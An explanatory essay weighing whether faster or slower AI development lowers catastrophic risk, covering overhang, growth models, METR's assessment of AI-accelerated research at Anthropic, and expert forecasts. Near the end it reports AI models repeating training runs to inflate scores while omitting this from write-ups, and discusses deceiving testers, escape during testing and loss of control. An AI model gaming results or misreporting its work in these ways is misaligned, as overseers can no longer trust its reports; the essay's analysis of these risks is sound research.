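The state risks, including nuclear war and natural disasters, total about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added. Most of the danger outside AI comes from new technologies such as synthetic biology. Even if those are counted, the delay would remove about 11 times as much risk as it added.

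But McAleese's figure of one percentage point a year is a guess. If a year of delay reduces AI risk by only 0.1 points, the benefit barely exceeds the 0.09 points of added risk from other catastrophes. This comparison overstates the added risk, because a pandemic during the extra year ruins a good future only if the AI would have turned out safe. At 50% AI risk, the added risk halves to about 0.045 points, and the benefit of waiting is still about twice as large. Yet if half of the risk Ord estimates for the century falls in the next 20 years, the added risk at least doubles and the advantage disappears. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two dangers and concludes that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational.

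This argument for speed also assumes that AI will help reduce the other dangers before it adds to them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that systems just short of AGI could give more people the ability to make bioweapons or raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a war. The years before superintelligence might then be the most dangerous, which is a reason to pass through them quickly but also not to enter them early. People can also reduce some of these dangers without waiting for superintelligence. McAleese favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which would avoid having to choose between more risk from AI and more risk from other sources.

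### Compute overhang

A pause could also make AI itself more dangerous later. Suppose governments ban large training runs for several years while factories keep making AI chips. The unused computing power that builds up is called a compute overhang. When the ban ends, developers can use it to train a much larger model than before, and abilities may jump. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes the worry that safety researchers would have less time to work with the best models and society would have less time to get used to each level of ability.

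The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagines three new generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, so that the same money buys 64 times as much computing. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, the performance a dollar buys would rise only 3.3-fold in that time. Most of a real overhang would come from having more chips. The world's AI computing power has recently tripled each year, and at that rate it would grow 27-fold over a three-year pause. Better algorithms could add another factor of 27.

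The next table shows the jump in effective compute available after a three-year pause, if developers keep the same share of the world's chips. The last column shows how long an increase of that size takes at the recent pace of 15× a year.

| What keeps growing during the pause | Possible jump | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 729× | 2.4 years |
| Chips only | 27× | 1.2 years |
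| Algorithms only | 27× | 1.2 years |
| Neither | None | None |

Even in the top row, effective compute grows by less than the roughly 3,400-fold increase expected without the pause. The overhang therefore removes much of the delay but doesn't bring dangerous AI forward. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* criticises people who confuse the claim that a pause would help less than it seems with the claim that it would do net harm. The second claim needs a further reason, such as that a sudden jump is much more dangerous than the same progress spread over years. That is plausible if the most useful safety work happens shortly before powerful AI arrives, because the jump would shorten this period.

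Developers may not catch up that fast, either. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* places the truth somewhere between two simple models. In one, developers return to the trend they would have followed without a pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate and stay behind that trend by the length of the pause. Governments could also make a jump smaller by raising the permitted size of training runs gradually instead of lifting a ban all at once.

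The catch-up model has little historical support. AI Impacts looked for technologies that had fallen behind an important input, such as engines or steel, and then leapt forward, but found no clear example. It counts land speed records as a partial exception, but the catch-up did not last, and few people work on breaking such records. The search is only weak reassurance, because those inputs improved far more slowly than AI computing does.

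OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 as a reason to move fast. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the argument as "practically a non sequitur", because building AI sooner doesn't solve alignment. It adds that Altman later built far more computing hardware. Building more chips enlarges the overhang that a future pause would leave, though Altman's conduct doesn't refute the argument. A pause on training alone would probably not stop companies from adding chips, because they also need them to serve customers. Avoiding a large overhang would therefore also require limits on chip production.

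### Growth and existential risk

Economic theory provides a broader argument for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a state risk that depends only on how advanced technology is. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the rate of catastrophe per year at that level. The probability that civilisation survives is e^(−X), where X is the total risk over all future years:

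X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ [δ(A) / (dA/dt)] dA

The first integral adds up the risk year by year, and the second adds it up over levels of technology. Faster growth increases dA/dt, so civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level. If the dangerous period lasts 50 years at a risk of 0.2% a year, X is 0.1 and civilisation has about a 90% chance of surviving. If technology develops twice as fast, the period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to about 95%.

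Faster progress only helps if the danger eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the danger to fall because rich societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk would then rise and later fall as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In one of their numerical examples, jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. In an updated abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say the growth rate with the lowest total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high".

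The conclusion becomes less clear if danger comes from developing new technology. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to some power ζ. If ζ is 1, going twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Doubling the speed lowers the total by about 30% if ζ is 0.5 and raises it by about 40% if ζ is 1.5. Good policy can make speed safer than this, since one protective measure, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, can cover several risky experiments at once. But this doesn't apply to safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

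Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster growth is disastrous, because protective measures improve with calendar time regardless of how fast technology grows. Civilisation may survive if technology grows slowly enough to keep the total risk finite, but with faster growth the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. The example resembles the worry that alignment takes years of sequential work, so their main result doesn't settle whether faster AI progress is safer. It concerns speeding up all technology together, whereas a burst of progress in AI may outpace safeguards.

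Their hopeful result also depends on governments responding sensibly. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier version of their work, objects that states may build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case in which growth itself gradually increases the danger. If developers fix an AI's values before anyone notices the problem, the AI may underestimate the risk, and possibly no one will take the measures that would lower it.

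A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a different problem: if risk is low now and will rise to a high peak before it falls, halting progress might be safer than continuing. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, halting progress forever makes catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to one. But at a risk of 0.01% a year, that would take 10,000 years on average, and most proposals to slow AI would last only years or decades.

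### How much risk would the benefits justify?

Faster progress could be worth pursuing even if it doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of human extinction for each year it is used. On these assumptions, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the annual risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is currently worth about six times a year's consumption.

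How long that takes depends on how much people value extra income as they get richer. If doubling someone's income halves the value they get from another dollar, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total extinction risk has reached one in three. If doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. If AI carries a 2% annual risk instead, the required ratio falls to five, which is below today's figure, so society should not use the AI at all.

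In Jones's models, longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than extra wealth does. In the second model, the risk from AI comes only once, at the start. Under the more cautious of two assumptions about income, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth. If AI also halves mortality, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the limit rises to 29%. These models leave out safety research and the option to wait. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds the option to wait and, after a correction in 2025, finds that pausing is best in some cases.

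Forecasters expect smaller benefits. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast AI's benefits in June and July 2026, after covering catastrophic risks in its previous survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. Growth in advanced economies would reach 5% a year in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with about 2% recently.

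More than a million fewer deaths a year from three diseases would be an enormous benefit, although many of the forecasters doubted that new treatments would soon overcome poverty and weak health systems. But the expected gains are well below those in Jones's example. With 5% growth and life expectancy multiplied by 95/85, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 8%, again under the more cautious assumption about income. Even 8% is on the high side, because the formula assumes the benefits start immediately. The forecasters also expected average life satisfaction worldwide to barely change by 2040, whether AI progress was fast or slow.

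In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom reaches a much higher limit by assuming much longer lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a safe superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If a safe superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

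Bostrom then adds the possibility of waiting while safety improves. The launch date that maximises average life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if launch happens today, r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, launching immediately is best. The table uses a starting risk of 50% and Bostrom's death rates of 2.5% and about 0.07%.

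| Yearly reduction in AI risk, relative to its current level | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The top row is very close to McAleese's assumption, because cutting a 50% risk by one percentage point is a relative reduction of 2%. On those numbers McAleese would wait, but Bostrom's formula favours launching immediately and accepting a 50% chance of extinction. They differ because McAleese counts only existential catastrophes, whose risk without AI is about 0.09% a year based on Ord's figures, while Bostrom counts every ordinary death, at 2.5% a year.

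*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people already alive, not future generations, so anyone who cares mainly about humanity's survival has little reason to adopt Bostrom's launch dates. Bostrom writes in the paper's discussion that considering only existing people is not necessarily the right view all things considered.

### Safety research on stronger models

Another argument for speed is that safety research would be most productive once AGI exists. Researchers could then test AGI itself and use it to help with their work, rather than study weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying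 it widely.

The plan works only if developers pause after reaching AGI. Bostrom acknowledges that it is unclear which company is ahead and that the leader's advantage is only a few months. A company that hurries to AGI and then cannot risk pausing faces the danger early, and it gets most of the windfall late or never. The length of the windfall is also an assumption. It would be shorter if the new system could deceive its testers, and testing could itself be dangerous if the system could escape.

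The benefit of delay during this final period depends on how developers use the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies state and step risks to AI itself. Running a model that might misbehave is a state risk, which recurs every month, while training a stronger one is a step risk, which comes with each gain in ability. If developers move more slowly but do no extra safety work, the total risk goes up, because they face the same risk from each gain and spend more months running dangerous systems.

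Gan's main scenario starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of permanently losing control of AI, a figure based on an example from the AI Futures Project. In Gan's alternative, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original path up to a year late. Because its computing power quadruples in a year, it can follow the path with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The growth in computing power that could cause an overhang therefore also makes the delay more useful.

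This plan reduces the risk to 8% even if safety research is only productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a set limit. Customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years. To stay under the limit, developers must cut the final model's risk 57-fold, which means halving it nearly six times. If they used all their chips for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's assumed productivity, or about 17 months in total. The plan allows 30 months, so no approach could meet the limit in time if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan warns that regulators would have to set the rules without knowing it.

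### Careful and careless developers

Slowing down could also give the lead to less careful developers. Bostrom warns that a pause might move AI development to less scrupulous companies, less cooperative countries or secret military programmes. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argues that a company or country that stops alone would mainly help "the least responsible actors". If careful developers drop out, average progress may be slower, but the first dangerous system may come from a developer with weaker safeguards.

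A leader can still slow down without losing its place. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader could use some of that time for safety work. If AI Impacts' catch-up model is right, the overhang that makes a pause riskier would also help the company that paused regain much of the lost ground afterwards. For a longer delay, the leader would need its rivals to slow down too. Speeding up the whole field would not help with this problem, because careless developers would speed up as much as careful ones.

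## What changes when AI speeds up AI research?

So far, people have set the pace of AI research. As AI models take over more of that work, each improvement helps produce the next, and progress can speed up even if developers add no chips, money or staff. Past trends would then understate future progress, because they come from a period when nearly all the researchers were human.

Many people worry more about AI speeding up AI research than about growth in compute. A steady trend, however steep, gives governments and safety researchers some idea of how long they have to prepare. If AI progress accelerates itself, they could lose most of that time before they notice the change. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, on a pilot study by METR, mentions economic models in which AI advances as much within months as it would in many years at the current rate.

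### How strong does the feedback have to be?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. AI progress might therefore not keep accelerating, even if AI could replace every human researcher.

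Their basic model has three quantities: the efficiency of AI algorithms (A), the capability of AI models (C), and the rate at which researchers improve the algorithms (Ȧ). An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. AI research speeds itself up if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency affects the pace of further gains in two ways. Past discoveries affect how quickly new ones are made, and better algorithms make models more capable, which lets them improve algorithms faster. If the combined effect is that further gains arrive more than 1% faster, the growth rate itself goes up.

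Suppose the first term is 0.4. If the loop through AI adds 0.5, the total is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7%. If the loop adds 0.7, the total is 1.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%. So a fairly small change in how useful AI is to researchers can determine whether progress slows or accelerates.

In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the first term alone is well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for AI to be different, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since developers introduced coding agents, which write and run code on their own. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a gain of 9% per point would make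 research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, while 15% would make it about seven times as productive.

That estimate suggests the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself, though the loop seems to be getting stronger. The estimate is very rough because it relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. The condition also assumes that developers add no compute or staff. In practice they add both every year, and even a weak loop makes those additions more useful, so AI can speed up research considerably before the process becomes self-sustaining.

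### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can usually judge a company's progress only from the models it releases. Anthropic gave METR's evaluators much closer access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The evaluators spent 11 weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29, and their combined effort came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use, mostly for data analysis. The team didn't try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

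Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. AP (2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than METR's.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
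|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× also unsurprising |
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9×, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Range across other ways to analyse the index | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4× |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A figure of 1.9× means Anthropic's models gained about as much in the past year as in the previous two. However, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. If METR changes its assumption about how difficulty varies across the tasks, the estimate can range from 1.1× to 2.9×. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark data alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

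Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4×. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a period before late 2025, which makes the later speedup look larger by comparison.

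The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including them makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then went back to its old pace, an argument the public models alone would allow. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimate from an earlier 1.7× to 1.9×.

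METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about the cause.

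If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace. AI would therefore be multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Most of this speedup comes from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.

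*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters at least as much as the doubling because it concerns future progress. It is also harder to check, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

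### Why a doubled pace implies a much larger speedup of researchers

Making a company's researchers twice as fast with AI can't alone double its overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's finding to estimate how much faster the researchers must be. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Suppose two years of progress in effective compute happened in one, while training compute grew no faster than before. Algorithms would have to provide all the extra progress. Epoch AI's growth rates, 5× a year for training compute and 3× for algorithms, together multiply effective compute by 15 each year, so two years of progress is 225×. Training compute would still contribute 5×, so algorithms would have to contribute 45×, a gain that used to take about three and a half years.

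Cotra's own estimate is that algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which implies that algorithms accounted for a larger share of past progress. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speedup and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

Next, researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, in the form

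pace of discovery = √(labour × experiments)

Without extra experiments, doubling the pace of AI research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. Without faster growth in compute, AI has to help more and more to keep research at double the old pace for months. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, and calls it very uncertain. This means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one day, not that there are ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

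The table below repeats the calculation for other speedups, using Epoch AI's growth rates and leaving out the final adjustment. The last column uses a stricter rule than Cotra's square-root rule. It assumes that half the time needed for each discovery goes to labour and half to running experiments, and that neither can replace the other.

| Overall speedup | Required speedup of algorithms | Required labour, square-root rule | Required labour, stricter rule |
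|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.7× | 3× | 7× |
| 1.4× | 2.0× | 4× | 140× |
| 2× | 3.5× | 12× | Impossible |
| 3× | 5.9× | 35× | Impossible |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3× or 3×, so even under Cotra's rule, the speedup could require anywhere from three to 35 times as much labour as before. Under the stricter rule, adding labour can at most halve the time per discovery. If METR is right about the doubling, either experiments limit research less than this rule assumes, or AI is also getting more out of each experiment.

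### Do researchers feel ten times faster?

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate fits informal polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is weak support for the estimate because staff voted with emoji on Slack and may have been thinking of the tasks AI helps with most, rather than all their work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

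Earlier reports had the same problem. In a March 2026 poll described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would do equally well if its technical staff lost all AI help but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay argues that such a large effect is very unlikely. Anthropic also expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than the poll suggested.

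In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and wording, and partly because METR's own research had found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

Counts of output are more objective, but they don't establish how much AI raises productivity. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality or usefulness.

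### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra's "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, meaning that better AI speeds up researchers further, so they produce still better AI sooner.

A simple calculation shows how a doubled pace could lead there so quickly. Anthropic made about as much progress in the 12 months to October 2026 as it would have made in two years at the old pace. Suppose the next two years' worth takes six months, and each further step of the same size takes half as long as the one before. All the remaining steps together then take no more than 12 months, however many there are. The total could be much longer if the steps shorten more slowly.

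| Time each step takes, compared with the one before | Progress in the next 12 months, at the old pace |
|---|---|
| Half as long | No limit |
| Two-thirds as long | 3.5 years |
| The same | 2 years |
| 25% longer | 1.6 years |

No real process could follow the top row forever, but it would only have to until AI reached superintelligence. METR's finding is no help in choosing between these rows, because it covers only the step that has already happened. If the feedback loop is as weak as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the steps will get longer unless developers keep adding compute and staff.

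The extrapolation also assumes that the doubling is real and that AI is its main cause. It assumes that higher scores on well-specified tasks will carry over to the parts of research that AI still does badly, that AI will get better at finding new ideas at least as fast as they get harder to find, and that developers will have enough computing power to test them. Each assumption is plausible, but Cotra's one-year figure requires all of them to hold, so it is best read as a possibility that the evidence no longer rules out. Even several years would be very short for the kinds of preparation that need calendar time.

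### What could hold the loop back?

Speeding up one part of a process makes the slow parts matter more. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work ten times faster and doesn't help with the rest, the whole process becomes only 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the whole process would be only ten times faster. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing most of the code. The company has since added an automated reviewer, so such limits can be temporary.

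Limits on computing power may be harder to overcome. Researchers need compute to run experiments, train new models and run the AI systems that help them. Past gains in algorithms also depended on steadily growing amounts of compute, and that growth may slow. Good data could also run short, though Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress lets developers do more with the same data.

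Another possible limit is that AI may be good at carrying out research but bad at having new ideas. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol could post-train a smaller model, Luna, from a brief prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Post-training refines a model's skills and behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. Sol found the training settings, chose the chips and ran the script. This saves people work, but it isn't the same as inventing a better training method.

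*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match the paper's results, though they had probably seen it in training. The models therefore struggled to carry out a known idea as well as to come up with new ones.

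The test covered only one method and used a demanding standard, a published success. Most research ideas fail, so many human researchers with the same budget might also have fallen short. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a similar outcome. In two case studies, agents spent six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors then graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

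### Can AI make better use of experiments?

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It is a benchmark for "research taste", the skill of choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions. It has eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies. A model designs experiments one after another, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model interprets the results. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard.

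Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it reached the same scores with less than half the experimental computing power. Its average cost per attempt was about a thirtieth of the experts'. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months, so models are apparently getting much quicker at reaching a good result without the best result they can reach improving any faster than before.

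This matters for the argument about bottlenecks, because a researcher who needs fewer experiments effectively has more computing power. In the stricter model above, ten times the labour alone can't double the overall pace. If each experiment is also worth 2.3 old ones, discoveries come 3.7 times as fast, just above the 3.5 required. At the bottom of the interval for Opus 5.5, the figure is only 2.1, and eight problems are a small sample for judging all of AI research. Even so, a shortage of experiments limits progress less reliably than it first appears to.

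TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose a good one. Anthropic tested smaller choices, using 129 moments from real work when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. An AI judge that knew how the work had turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the human's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, since most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still choose the direction.

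### From faster research to catastrophe

METR measured how fast one company's models improve on well-specified tasks. Several more things would have to happen for this improvement to lead to a catastrophe, and there is much less evidence for them.

The models would first have to gain dangerous abilities at a similar pace. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from broad ones that matter in the wider world, and warn that only the narrow ones might accelerate. Epoch AI's test of six recent models on its own research tasks fits that concern. Hong reports that all six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, fell short of the standard it expects from employees. Cyberattacks may be an exception, because a computer can easily check whether an attack has worked. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model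 capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

For faster AI research to increase the danger, safety work would also have to fall behind, and there is some direct evidence on this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree. Claude Fable 5 chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another human researcher. But Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal's capabilities problems. The comparison is imperfect because the tests used different models and TasteVal had objective scores. Still, it fits the argument that AI will speed up capabilities research more than the parts of safety research that depend on judgement.

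How a company divides its effort between capabilities and safety research also matters. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Outsiders therefore have an estimate of how fast capabilities are accelerating at Anthropic, but no comparable estimate for safety.

The last step is a loss of control, which Anthropic says could happen if AI builds its own successors. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' wishes. Such faults could pass from one generation to the next, becoming more common and harder to understand until people can no longer correct them. Anthropic also thinks well-behaved models might find safety methods that people have missed, or stop the process if they find none. Competition makes a loss of control more likely. Transformer's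 *When AI starts writing itself* describes major incentives for companies to take humans out of the loop.

Nobody has observed faults compounding in this way. Researchers have seen AI misreport its own research, which would make such faults harder to catch. In Epoch AI's test, both original models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would improve their scores, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. The researchers found this because they checked everything, but such checking becomes harder as AI does more of the work.

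Despite its findings on speed, METR agreed with Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

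## What risks do forecasters give for fast and for slow progress?

METR's judgement that the risk was low applied to models Anthropic already had. Comparing fast with slow progress means estimating the risk in possible futures, so researchers have to rely on people's judgement and have begun to ask AI models as well.

### The panel and its scenarios

The most direct comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025 to collect regular forecasts about AI. At launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, usually outside AI.

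The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the panel's ninth survey, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did so for two scenarios that differ in what AI can do by the end of 2030.

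In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In LEAP's first survey, this means that AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can write literature reviews like a good PhD student, but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer treatments on its own. Both scenarios describe what AI can do, regardless of how much people use it.

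The numbers depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. MIT defined catastrophe differently from LEAP, and its list of risks includes fraud and discrimination, so the two sets of figures can't be compared.

### A fivefold difference

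The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. The middle row, which is not conditional on the pace of progress, appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Not specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

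The experts' risk estimates are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. The gap widens from about one percentage point by 2030 to four by 2050 and eight by 2100. The experts therefore seem to think that rapid progress adds to the total risk this century. If it only brought the danger forward, the gap should narrow over time, as people in the slow scenario came to face the same systems.

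Timing could still explain some of the gap in 2100. If progress is slow until 2030, the most dangerous systems might not arrive until after 2100, if at all. This may also explain why the risk varies so much more with speed in LEAP's forecasts than in Eli Lifland's, which ranged only from 45% to 65%. Lifland assumed that AGI arrives, whereas LEAP's slow scenario leaves that open.

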